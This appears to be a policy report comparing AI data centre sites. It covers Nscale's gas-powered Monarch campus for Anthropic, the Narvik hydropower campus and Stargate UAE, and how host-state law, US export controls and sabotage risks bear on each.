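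Anthropic signed a compute contract with Nscale on 25 August 2026. It will pay up to $44.6 billion over six years for about 460 MW, according to Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, and the later stock exchange filing. This fills the first of three planned buildings, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Some of Monarch's capacity will be used to run Claude rather than for training (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Bloomberg*, 2026). In October the two companies were reportedly discussing a second deal of similar value (DCD, *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*).

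Anthropic's 460 MW is twice the power of the whole Narvik campus. It is also a third of the 1.37 GW that Nscale had running or under contract at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). If it provided as much computing per megawatt as Epoch AI expects from Narvik's first buildings, it would supply about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, more than any site in the world has now.

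Anthropic's contract for gas-powered compute works out to about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with $11.5 million for Microsoft's first Narvik contract. Its chips are newer and its terms differ, so gas power doesn't explain the higher price. But Anthropic didn't demand a discount for going without hydropower.

### What on-site gas offers

Monarch's main attraction is the amount of electricity it could have. Nscale plans 2 GW of generation by the first half of 2028 and says the site could eventually support more than 8 GW. Northern Norway's entire demand averaged about 2.1 GW in the spring of 2026. No Nordic grid company could promise one customer that much electricity without building power stations and lines first.

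Nscale also avoids the grid queue. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* describes a plan to generate power from gas behind the meter (on the customer's side of any grid connection). The gas would come from the nearby Appalachian fields through several pipelines, and the site would also have batteries. A dry winter wouldn't affect the supply, and Nscale could add generators as it signed customers. It would still depend on the pipelines and on its own staff to keep the power running.

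Sævold (2026), in *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*, reports that Monarch should start operating in late 2027, less than two years after Nscale bought it. Narvik will have taken about four years from the first land clearing. However, Monarch's date is only a promise, and the site's previous owner had already done some of the preparation. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, so the schedule is ambitious but possible.

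An American site is also easier to use for the most sensitive work, because any American developer using one avoids questions about export permission. OpenAI also has a principle of keeping the most advanced infrastructure in the United States, though this doesn't bind Anthropic.

### What it costs

Running 460 MW all year takes 4 TWh. Generating that with gas engines would release close to two million tonnes of carbon dioxide, not counting cooling or methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Running the full 1.35 GW on gas would release five to six million tonnes, more than a tenth of Norway's national emissions. Narvik's hydropower releases almost nothing. Moving Anthropic's work to a Nordic site would therefore cut emissions substantially if there was spare hydropower to run it, but much of that gain would disappear if the move forced other Nordic customers to use gas power.

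A carbon price probably wouldn't change Anthropic's choice. At $100 a tonne, two million tonnes would cost $200 million a year, less than three per cent of what Anthropic will pay Nscale.

A developer who orders large gas turbines now may wait about five years. Nscale instead chose Caterpillar generator sets, which are much smaller and use piston engines like those in a ship or a lorry. If each produced 2.5 MW, Monarch would need 800 of them for 2 GW. The failure of any one engine would matter little, but Nscale would have to buy, install and maintain hundreds of them. Two gigawatts is 48 per cent more than the planned computing capacity. That margin is within the 30 to 70 per cent range that the IEA calculates for sites with their own gas plants, though cooling will use some of the extra power.

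Stanciuc puts the cost of the campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. That leaves $24 billion for everything else. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for land, buildings and utility works is $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $16 billion for the 1.35 GW first phase. If the $71 billion covers only that phase, the power plant accounts for roughly $8 billion.

At ten per cent a year, $8 billion of capital adds about $68 to the cost of each megawatt-hour the computers use. Fuel would add about $33 if gas costs $4 per million British thermal units. Monarch's electricity might therefore cost around $100 per megawatt-hour before maintenance, compared with the $40 to $50 that Epoch AI gives for Narvik. For 460 MW, the difference is about $220 million a year, or 11 days of Anthropic's payments. Even if this rough estimate is wrong by a factor of three, Anthropic would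 still have good reason to take the site that opens first.

Raising the money is harder than paying for the gas. The Anthropic buildings still lacked committed financing in November, according to Rijo, and the $71 billion is almost five times Nscale's valuation in March. Anthropic can also end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a delivery deadline, so if the financing is delayed, Nscale could lose part of the agreement it needs to raise the money.

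Narvik is the smaller, safer project, and its $790 million bank loan seems to be an advantage, but Monarch needs about 90 times as much money. Epoch AI argued in August, using Anthropic as an example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing capacity. That may be true of Anthropic, but Nscale has to borrow on much worse terms than its customer could.

### Are the allied sites big enough to matter?

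The first argument for these sites is that they can run inference, which already uses more energy than training and doesn't need a giant campus. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory average 157 MW of IT power. A finished Narvik campus, at about 195 MW, would be larger than that average and small only compared with the few largest sites.

American plans also fall through. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI withdrew from an expansion at Abilene, and that Lordstown, Ohio, home to another Stargate site, has banned future data centres. A developer with contracts in both Norway and Texas is less vulnerable to a single town council's decision or a late transformer delivery. Narvik already has its 230 MW of grid capacity, and using it doesn't take gas engines or places in the grid queue from American projects.

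Whether Narvik adds to the world's frontier compute depends on which is scarcer, electricity or chips. If American developers have chips that they can't plug in, every megawatt in Norway lets them run more of them. If chips are scarcer, Microsoft's 82,000 chips would have gone to another site, and Norway mainly changes where they run. Both seem partly true at the end of 2026, because grid connections are late in many places and high-end memory is still short.

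The argument against these sites mattering much for frontier compute is that they are small. All the allied projects in the table would use around 2.7 GW if every one were finished, and only about 500 MW of that is at sites that are running or under construction with a likely user. The sites in Epoch AI's directory, most of them American, have a total capacity of 19.6 GW including cooling. In Texas alone, developers and other large customers have asked for 230 GW, a thousand times Narvik's 230 MW. Even if only a tenth of that demand is real, Narvik's capacity would equal just one per cent of it.

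Host countries are already rationing electricity, which limits how many more sites like Narvik can be built. Allied countries can give a company like Microsoft useful extra capacity for running models and for reinforcement learning, but they can't do much to relieve an American power shortage. If the trend in single-site power continues for another ten months, the increase at the largest campus alone will equal the power of about five Narviks.

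## What the host state's laws and alliances protect, and what they do not

A government can always take control of a data centre on its own soil by force. Laws and alliances determine whether it needs a legal reason to do so, whether a judge can stop it, how much it has to pay, and whether anyone abroad would help the company.

Stargate UAE is the natural comparison for Narvik, because OpenAI announced both under the same programme. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. SoftBank, Nvidia and Cisco are partners. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. As chairman, he could ask for something from the site without using any law.

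### Seizing the site

Section 105 of Norway's constitution lets the state take private property for public use only if it pays full compensation. At the IEA's cost per kilowatt, the finished Narvik campus would be worth roughly $9 billion to $11.5 billion. Nscale could ask the courts to rule on the amount and on whether the seizure was lawful. Norway has a sovereign wealth fund of about $2 trillion and could afford the compensation, but Microsoft would still lose months finding other computers. If war threatens, an emergency act from 1950 lets the government issue decrees that depart from ordinary law, and the armed forces can requisition property in return for payment.

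A Norwegian government is much more likely to change the rules around an investment than to seize it. In 2011 and 2012, foreign investors including a Canadian pension fund, the German insurer Allianz and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought into Gassled, the pipeline network that carries Norwegian gas to Europe. The oil ministry then cut the tariffs for future use of the pipelines by 90 per cent. The investors' companies sued the state and lost in all three courts, finally in the Supreme Court in 2018. They had a fair hearing from independent judges but won nothing. Nscale would probably do no better in court if Norway copied Sweden's electricity tax.

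The UAE's constitution also provides for just compensation, but a foreign company has less reason to trust the local judges in a dispute with the ruling family. Companies often avoid those judges by agreeing to arbitration abroad or to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial district that applies English common law. The partners have not published the contracts for Stargate UAE, so outsiders don't know which they chose.

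An investor can win in arbitration and still not get its site back. Djibouti took over a container terminal from DP World, Dubai's port operator, in 2018. Arbitrators in London awarded DP World compensation, but it did not recover the terminal.

The UAE's own property abroad is the better deterrent. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which sets out the American export rules for the country, values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Washington could freeze some of it in retaliation for a seizure. But OpenAI can't, and a president might not want to quarrel with a military partner over one company's computers.

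### Cutting the power

Norway's Energy Act lets the authorities ration electricity in extraordinary circumstances, by limiting deliveries or requisitioning power. The rationing regulations put life and health first, vital public services second, and business third. A data centre serving Microsoft's customers would mostly belong in the third group. The authorities have not used these powers under the present electricity market, even in the tight winters of 2003 and 2010. The full reservoirs around Narvik make rationing less likely there than in the south. If rationing happened, Nscale could challenge unfair treatment, but unlike the owner of a seized building, it would have no right to full compensation.

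In Abu Dhabi, government-controlled companies buy and transmit the electricity and own much of the generation. The emirate has plenty of gas and nuclear power and strong commercial reasons to keep its showcase data centre running. If it did cut the supply for political reasons, OpenAI would have no independent regulator to turn to. OpenAI might also prefer not to complain, because a public dispute could put its other business in the emirate at risk. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes a series of new agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, energy companies and sovereign investors.

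### Getting at data and model weights

Norwegian police normally need a court order to search a company's computers, and they can order people who work with a system to help them get into it. The military intelligence service may collect communications that cross the border, but the Oslo District Court must approve its searches in advance. Parliament did not design either power for copying a commercial AI model and using it.

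Section 2-5 of Norway's Security Act of 2018 lets the cabinet make any decision necessary to prevent a more than insignificant threat to national security, even if another law allows the activity. Ministers could use it to stop a dangerous project or expel a customer. They would find it hard to justify taking a copy of an AI model under a power meant for preventing threats. The company could go to court, although Norwegian judges tend to defer to the government on security.

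The UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government data and data held by the security authorities. Critics expect the government to use whatever access it has. An opinion article in Inkstick compares the country's digital surveillance with that of China and Iran, and *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf rulers could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. OpenAI responds that it controls access to its models itself. That may be enough to refuse an official's request, but it offers less protection if the official can threaten an engineer with prison, and a court in Abu Dhabi is unlikely to stop him.

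This is the biggest difference between the two hosts. A company can insure a building or sue for its value, but once a government has copied a model, nobody can undo it.

### Keeping things in, and keeping a share

A host could also ban the export of chips or models. Norway requires licences to export listed dual-use goods, and the UAE has similar controls. A ban would usually do developers little harm, because they rarely want old chips back and they keep other copies of their models. Sending a terabyte of weights over a 100-gigabit line takes 80 seconds, so even a short warning would give a developer time to copy a new model out of the country. A ban could do more harm to a long training run if its latest results exist only at the site.

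Demanding a share of the computing capacity would be more useful to a host, and Norway has long made similar demands of companies that use its natural resources. From the early twentieth century, it let private companies build large hydropower plants on condition that the plants passed to the state free of charge after some decades. The Supreme Court upheld this condition in 1918. In 2007 the EFTA Court, which rules on Norway's obligations under its agreement with the European Union, found that the system discriminated against private and foreign owners. Norway then kept the plants in Norwegian ownership by reserving control of large hydropower for public owners. Power companies must also sell up to a tenth of a large plant's output to local municipalities at a price close to cost.

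Norway did not ask for a share of the Narvik campus's computing power. Microsoft has now contracted for all of it, so the government would have to pass a new law or pay to get a share. A tenth of the campus would be 23 MW, or about 8,200 of its 82,000 chips, and would cost roughly $265 million a year to rent at the rate in Microsoft's first contract. By comparison, Norway's national supercomputer, Olivia, opened in 2025 with 304 GPUs. The licensing scheme the government proposed in November 2026 could include a share for future sites.

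Abu Dhabi bargained harder than Norway. Its May 2025 framework with President Trump reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that G42 would get far more computing power than the previous American rules allowed. The UAE, an autocracy, thus secured computing capacity for a national company, while democratic Norway got a promise of surplus capacity that lapsed when the customer changed.

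### Screening the investors

Norway's ownership controls have a large gap. Under the Security Act, a buyer has to notify the government of a large stake in a company only if the government has already brought that company under the act. Parliament voted in 2023 to lower the notification threshold from a third of the shares to 10 per cent. The government doesn't always publish its decisions about which companies the act covers, and it is not publicly known whether Kvandal is one of them. If it isn't, Aker could transfer its half of the site to a London company in March 2026 without the buyer having to notify the government.

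The cabinet can still step in under section 2-5. In March 2021 it stopped Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, which makes ship engines, to a Russian-controlled company. It was unusual for the cabinet to intervene in a sale already under way. In December 2023 a government committee recommended a proper screening law for foreign investment. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have such laws. Britain's 2021 law requires buyers to report deals in data infrastructure and AI, and lets ministers reopen some unreported deals up to five years later.

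Investment screening protects the host state from investors but gives the developer little protection. Microsoft might welcome a Norwegian veto over who buys Nscale, but the same veto could block a rescue if Nscale ran out of money.

### Which hosts need an American licence

The United States controls the export of advanced AI chips, so an allied host depends on the US government to obtain them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. The rule also created approval schemes for trusted data centre operators and put the most capable AI models under export control, according to the entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

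Under the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries were capped at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, though approved companies could exceed the cap. An American cloud company with worldwide approval had to keep at least half its AI computing in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes this as an attempt to keep most AI data centres in America and allied countries.

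Iceland was in the capped tier even though it is a founding member of NATO. Nscale's 4,600 Blackwell chips at Verne would have used nearly a quarter of the country's limit.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the rule on the books. It argued that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", Kharon reported. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, was still examining the press release's legal status in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, so for 18 months anyone planning a data centre in Norway had to rely on the US government's promise not to enforce the rule.

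The old country groups matter again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives its most favourable treatment to Group A:5. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, a copy of the official list from January 2026, lists Norway, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Canada in that group. Sweden and Britain also belong to it.

| Host | Tier in January 2025 rule | In Group A:5 | Country-based licence for advanced chips, December 2026 |
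|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Allied | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Allied | Yes | No |
| Denmark | Allied | Yes | No |
| Finland | Allied | Yes | No |
| Iceland | Capped | Yes | No |
| Canada | Allied | Yes | No |
| Britain | Allied | Yes | No |
| UAE | Capped | Since July 2026 | Yes, except for approved buyers |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence for the chips if the destination is in a country group Washington regards as risky, or is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. They also need one to sell them to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever the chips go. The November rule removed the special control on model weights, so a developer can send an unreleased model to Narvik without that kind of licence.

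The Nordic countries could lose their good standing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows the commerce secretary to add to the list of five countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. If Norway joined the list, Microsoft might therefore continue to receive chips while a Norwegian or British customer had to apply for a licence.

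### The terms for Abu Dhabi

In July 2026 the US moved the UAE into export-control Country Group A:5, which includes the Nordic countries, but the UAE cannot get AI chips as freely as they can. The buyer and every user of the chips must be on an approved list, which includes Emirati government agencies and armed forces, several American AI companies and their subsidiaries, and G42 and its cloud business, Core42. Other companies can apply to join the list. According to the Federal Register notice, the US Bureau of Industry and Security also intends to look favourably on chip exports involving MGX, the Emirati fund that backs part of Stargate.

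G42 and Core42 will also lose their automatic approval unless they become American companies by April 2027. (The notice's introduction gives the deadline as the 6th, while *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives it as the 10th.) American courts and regulators could reach an American parent company more easily, but the buildings would stay where they are, and the change would not affect Sheikh Tahnoon's position in Abu Dhabi.

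Other safeguards came before that. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, both companies gave security assurances to their governments, and G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Under the 2025 framework, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting the chips. BIS has an export control officer in the country. The governments have never published the full agreement. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* observed that the administration had not disclosed crucial details and might not have settled them.

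These terms protect well against smuggling, but much less against an Emirati official who leaves the chips where they are and uses them for something else. In any case, the armed forces may now receive such chips without a licence, subject to general bans on certain uses.

### Gulf money and Chinese tenants

Allied and autocratic interests are hard to separate even in the ownership of these projects. MGX reportedly agreed to put $7 billion into the American Stargate venture, compared with $19 billion each from OpenAI and SoftBank. Lee reports that Gulf funds were also discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion. Nscale has reportedly raised money from the Gulf too, though any Gulf investor holds a smaller stake than Aker. A minority shareholder can't order staff at Narvik to copy a model, but a company that needs a fund's money for its next project will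 take the fund's wishes into account.

China's ByteDance has two tenancies in Norway. One is TikTok's data centre at Hamar, in the southeast, which has a planned capacity of 150 MW, about two-thirds of Narvik's, according to Viseth. TikTok wanted to store European users' data in Europe, and the centre was built for it by Green Mountain, a Norwegian company that the Israeli property group Azrieli bought in 2021. Data stored in Europe can still be accessed from other countries, however. In May 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European data remotely.

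ByteDance is also the customer for Nscale's Glomfjord site, which could need a licence under the new American rule. Since November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China. That is about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, or roughly one megawatt of equipment. Glomfjord was already running several times that in October. If ByteDance already uses the site and the chips are recent Nvidia models, Nscale probably has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

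An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video in a TikTok feed. Hamar and Glomfjord may qualify, depending on what ByteDance runs there. Using the same chips to train a general AI model would not qualify. So Norway can be in the most trusted country group and still have a site that needs American permission, because the requirement depends on the tenant.

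### What "sovereign" means when Microsoft rents the chips

In July 2025 Nscale promised "sovereign AI infrastructure" at Narvik, in line with European regulation. It and Aker were to be OpenAI customers themselves, using models that ran on the site. With Microsoft as the tenant, control looks like this:

| Part of the operation | Who controls it | What Norway can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | Nscale | Tax, inspect or expropriate them |
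| Daily running | Nordscale, 49% owned by Nordkraft | Enforce Norwegian law on its staff |
| Electricity | Statnett and Nordkraft | Ration it |
| Choice of customers and work | Microsoft | Restrict it by law or buy capacity |
| Customers' data | Microsoft and its customers | Search it with a court order |
| Future chips | Nvidia, under American export rules | Ask Washington |

Norway can shut the campus down but can't make it do any particular work. The power to shut it down would matter in a crisis, but it wouldn't help a Norwegian hospital that needs a model to keep running.

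American authorities can also obtain data stored in Norway. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers that receive a valid order to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland for four years before Congress passed the act and ended the case. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had not happened.

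Microsoft can contest an order that conflicts with European data protection law. It also lets European customers hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored files well. Running a model is harder to protect, because the chips normally have to work on unencrypted data. Special hardware can shield that work from the data centre's staff, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

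A foreign government might also order a provider to stop serving a customer. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European services. This promise offers some protection, although American judges would decide the case.

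Norwegian ownership would offer only limited protection if Microsoft remained the tenant, because the CLOUD Act applies to the company that controls the data. A host that wants computing power it can rely on should buy some of the capacity, choose who operates the software, and hold its own encryption keys. The 8,200 chips in the example above would be plenty for Norwegian public services, which do not need 230 MW.

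### Quarrels between allies

In January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs of 10 per cent, rising to 25 per cent, unless Denmark agreed to sell Greenland. The eight included Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Britain, so the threat covered every allied host in the table except Iceland and Canada. He withdrew it within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general. In December 2025, Denmark's military intelligence service had warned that the United States was using economic pressure on its allies and no longer ruled out military force against them.

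Canada has had a longer dispute with the United States. Trump repeatedly suggested that it should become the 51st American state, raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent in 2025, and broke off trade talks over a tax on digital services. Canada dropped the tax the day before the first payments were due. This dispute makes British Columbia's decision to give data sovereignty 30 of 100 points seem more reasonable.

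Allies also disagree over access to data. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups, including those of users abroad. Washington objected, and said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the order, but British ministers reportedly issued a narrower one soon afterwards. Nscale's headquarters are in London, so British courts may also matter to its customers, along with Norwegian ones.

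No Nordic or Canadian data centre appears to have lost any chips because of these disputes. The United States used tariffs and kept its allies in the favoured export group throughout. For an American developer, that is good evidence that the sites are safe from trade quarrels. It is less reassuring for a host government, because the United States had more leverage in each dispute, and a country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American cloud services gives it still more.

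The UAE has no treaty like NATO's, but its status improved while that of America's oldest allies was under threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* cites the country's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In February 2026, Semafor quoted Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for Gulf states, which hope that Washington will defend countries where American companies have expensive computers. Semafor called that argument untested. An autocratic host can therefore be a close American security partner, so a developer can learn little about a host's courts from its being called "allied".

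### Where analysts would put the data centres

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American sites in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the largest clusters would become as important to national security as nuclear weapons, and that a dictator who hosted them could seize the chips or pass the model weights to China. He is probably right about the few models that are that sensitive, but most AI work is less so. A data centre in Narvik that handles European customers' queries doesn't need the protection of a weapons laboratory, and moving it to Texas would add another project to an already long queue.

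The Biden administration's tiers for chip exports were the most complete plan for relying on allies. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described the wider strategy as a "small yard and high fence", with strict controls on a few dangerous technologies. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University doubts that such a defensive approach can work for a technology with so many uses. Export rules also can't supply the electricity to run the chips they steer towards Norway or Canada, and Norway has since stopped reserving electricity for new data centres.

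David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, defended the Gulf deals in 2025 by arguing that smuggling is easy to detect. AI servers come in racks that weigh about two tonnes, so an inspector can visit and count them. But counting them doesn't show what they are computing or who has copied a model. Sacks also argued that if America refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from China's Huawei. According to *Trump’s AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese companies moved in with few conditions after Washington restricted sales to the Gulf in 2023, which gives this argument some support.

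The Columbia centre argues that the Gulf risks are serious, but that governments can overcome them if they weigh them honestly against the alternatives. This is reasonable advice for a government that has not yet signed a contract, but it becomes much harder to follow once American developers depend on a gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi, because switching the site off would also hurt those developers.

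In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, object mainly to dependence. They argue that the United States has only just escaped its reliance on Gulf oil and should not repeat the mistake with AI. The best reply is that chips differ from oil because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and America and its partners supply the replacements. A ruler who abused a cluster would soon be left with worn-out or obsolete chips. That would deter a patient ruler from stealing capacity, but not one who wanted a single copy of a model.

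In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) asked what the United States had received in return for the easing of July 2026. The published rule gives only a partial answer, mentioning military help, investment, better export controls and the condition that G42 become American. For its most sensitive models, a developer would want a judge in Abu Dhabi who could refuse the national security adviser, and no export licence can provide that.

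## Sabotage, espionage and war: the threats that remain

Norwegian courts can stop a minister from seizing a data centre, but hacking, arson and cruise missile strikes would remain threats. The table separates the threats that depend heavily on the host government from those that would exist under almost any government.

| Threat | Role of the host government | Change from Abu Dhabi to Narvik |
|---|---|---|
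| Remote hacking | Small | Little |
| Bribed staff | Moderate, through policing | Probably some improvement |
| Staff coerced by the host | Decisive | Large improvement |
| Tampered equipment | Small | Little |
| Cut data cables | Small | Better routes to Europe |
| Sabotage of the power supply | Moderate, through policing | Unclear |
| Missiles and drones | Moderate, through alliances and air defence | Much safer at present |

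### Hacking, staff and equipment

Hackers can exploit a software flaw or a stolen administrator's password over a network from anywhere in the world. In its *National Threat Assessment 2026*, Norway's domestic security service, PST, expects several foreign cyber operations in the country to succeed in 2026. It considers hacking the main intelligence threat from China. Salt Typhoon, a group with links to private Chinese security firms, has already broken into vulnerable network devices in Norwegian organisations. Norway's advantage over the UAE is that the Norwegian government has little reason to help hackers. The UAE's government controls the country's telephone companies and could let an attacker in through the local network.

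Hackers can also attack the machinery around the computers. On 7 April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt, because the riverbed could carry about 40 times as much. The owner suspected a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the internet. Beate Gangås, the head of PST, publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers that August. PST calls the operation unsophisticated and thinks its aim may have been to attract attention.

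An attacker at Narvik could try to stop the coolant pumps. The chips would overheat quickly, but they switch themselves off before they suffer serious damage, so the site would probably lose hours of computing time but no hardware.

A foreign intelligence service can bribe an engineer in either country, and sometimes the engineer offers first. In 2024, PST arrested a Norwegian who had offered information to Russia and Iran. A court convicted him in 2025, and he appealed. PST also warns of North Korean developers who use forged identities to get remote jobs at Western companies. Such a developer could work on software for the Narvik data centre without going there.

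Coercion depends much more on the country. About nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and many have a residence permit tied to their job. An official who wants an engineer's password can threaten to deport him. In Norway, the pressure is more likely to come from abroad. PST fears, for example, that Russia will make Ukrainian refugees cooperate by threatening their families. An engineer at Narvik who receives such a threat can go to the police and expect help.

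Tampered equipment poses much the same risk at both sites, because they buy the same Nvidia chips from the same suppliers. Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) counts supply chains among the central risks of 2026, according to *The threat landscape and Norwegian petroleum activities* by Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made electric bus inside a mountain, away from outside signals, and found that the manufacturer had remote access to its battery and power controls for updates. Ruter found no misuse. Data centres also have batteries, pumps and power supplies that accept remote updates, and a buyer can't easily tell a maintenance connection from one meant for an attacker.

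Location affects only some of the ways to steal model weights. A thief who breaks into the developer's network or Microsoft's cloud management software can copy a model without going near Narvik. Location matters more if the thief has to enter the building or needs help from local staff, and most of all if the host government is the thief. Moving from Abu Dhabi to Norway largely removes the threat from the host and reduces the threat from coerced staff, but does little about remote theft. If the developer adds Narvik to its existing sites instead of replacing one of them, it has another copy of the model to guard.

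### Cables under the sea

Ships have repeatedly damaged cables in Nordic waters. Investigators have found it much easier to identify the ship than to prove the damage was deliberate.

| Date | Damage | Outcome of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Over 4 km of a research cable vanished off Vesterålen, northern Norway | Police identified no culprit |
| January 2022 | One of two data cables to Svalbard | Police suspected human activity but lacked evidence |
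| October 2023 | A gas pipeline and data cables in the Baltic | China said one of its ships caused the pipeline damage by accident |
| November 2024 | Cables from Finland to Germany and from Sweden to Lithuania | Swedish investigators couldn't establish whether a Chinese ship acted deliberately |
| December 2024 | A power cable and four data cables in the Gulf of Finland | A Finnish court dismissed the case against the tanker's officers |
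| January 2025 | A cable between Latvia and Sweden | Swedish prosecutors concluded that it was an accident |

None of these investigations proved that Russia had ordered the damage. The Finnish case also shows the limits of independent courts. In October 2025 the Helsinki court ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the tanker Eagle S had dragged its anchor outside Finland's territorial waters.

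Svalbard stayed online in 2022 because it had a second cable. Narvik has more options than an island, since fibre can run south through Norway or east along the railway into Sweden. Requests from most of Europe could reach the campus almost entirely over land, with short sea crossings around Denmark. Neither Nscale nor Microsoft appears to have published the campus's fibre routes, so it's hard to tell whether two supposedly separate connections share a bridge or a tunnel.

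The Gulf is more exposed than Norway. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 17 cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026 the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz were both conflict zones. Traffic can be rerouted only if the remaining cables have enough capacity. Narvik is therefore a better place than the Gulf to serve European users, but work shared with American data centres still has to cross the Atlantic.

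### Lines over the mountains

The main power lines around Narvik run south towards Salten, north to Balsfjord and east into Sweden. They cross too much mountain country for anyone to guard every pylon, but losing one line shouldn't black out the area, because the others can carry at least part of the load. The substation beside the campus is a more serious weakness, because new transformers take a long time to arrive.

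Attackers can cut the power without a foreign state's help. In September 2025, arsonists undeterred by German courts and police burned cables on two pylons in Berlin, cutting off about 50,000 customers, some for more than two days. An anonymous letter claiming responsibility named a nearby technology park as the target.

Narvik is installing backup generators, but they can't replace the grid for long. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 108 MW data centre would burn nearly 650,000 litres a day, or around 16 tanker loads. Generators make sense for a broken power line, but if the site lost a main transformer, Microsoft would have to move its work elsewhere.

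There are no good public figures for comparing power sabotage in Norway and the UAE. Norwegian newspapers report minor incidents and debate who was responsible, while the Emirati press is not free to do the same. So a shorter list of known incidents in Abu Dhabi would be weak evidence that it was safer than Norway.

### What Norway's security services expect

The Norwegian Intelligence Service, which is part of the military, monitors threats from abroad, and PST deals with those inside the country. The intelligence service's *Focus 2026* (2026) is its latest yearly assessment of developments that affect Norwegian security. In the 2024 edition, the service warned that Russia had spent years mapping Norway's oil and gas infrastructure, both on the ground and online.

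PST has become more worried about Russian sabotage during 2026. In February it said only that Russian intelligence "may see benefit" in sabotage in Norway, most likely against property and transport connected with aid to Ukraine. On 12 November it raised its assessment of the threat. *Norway Warns of Russian Sabotage* (Teige, 2026) reports that PST pointed to a rise in completed attacks, failed attempts and foiled plots across Europe after a quieter 2025.

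News in English's *PST sharpens its warnings of terrorism, sabotage and spying in Norway* (2026) reports that PST now sees "good reason" to believe Russian officers will plan and attempt sabotage in Norway within a year. In its terrorism assessments, PST uses "good reason to expect" to mean "likely". It considers defence companies and their suppliers the most probable targets. Energy sites could also be at risk, according to InternetUA's *У Норвегії заявили про зростання загрози російських диверсій* (2026), which relays Reuters. Reuters' *Norway's security service sees stepped-up Russian espionage in Arctic* (2026) described the same concern about energy in February.

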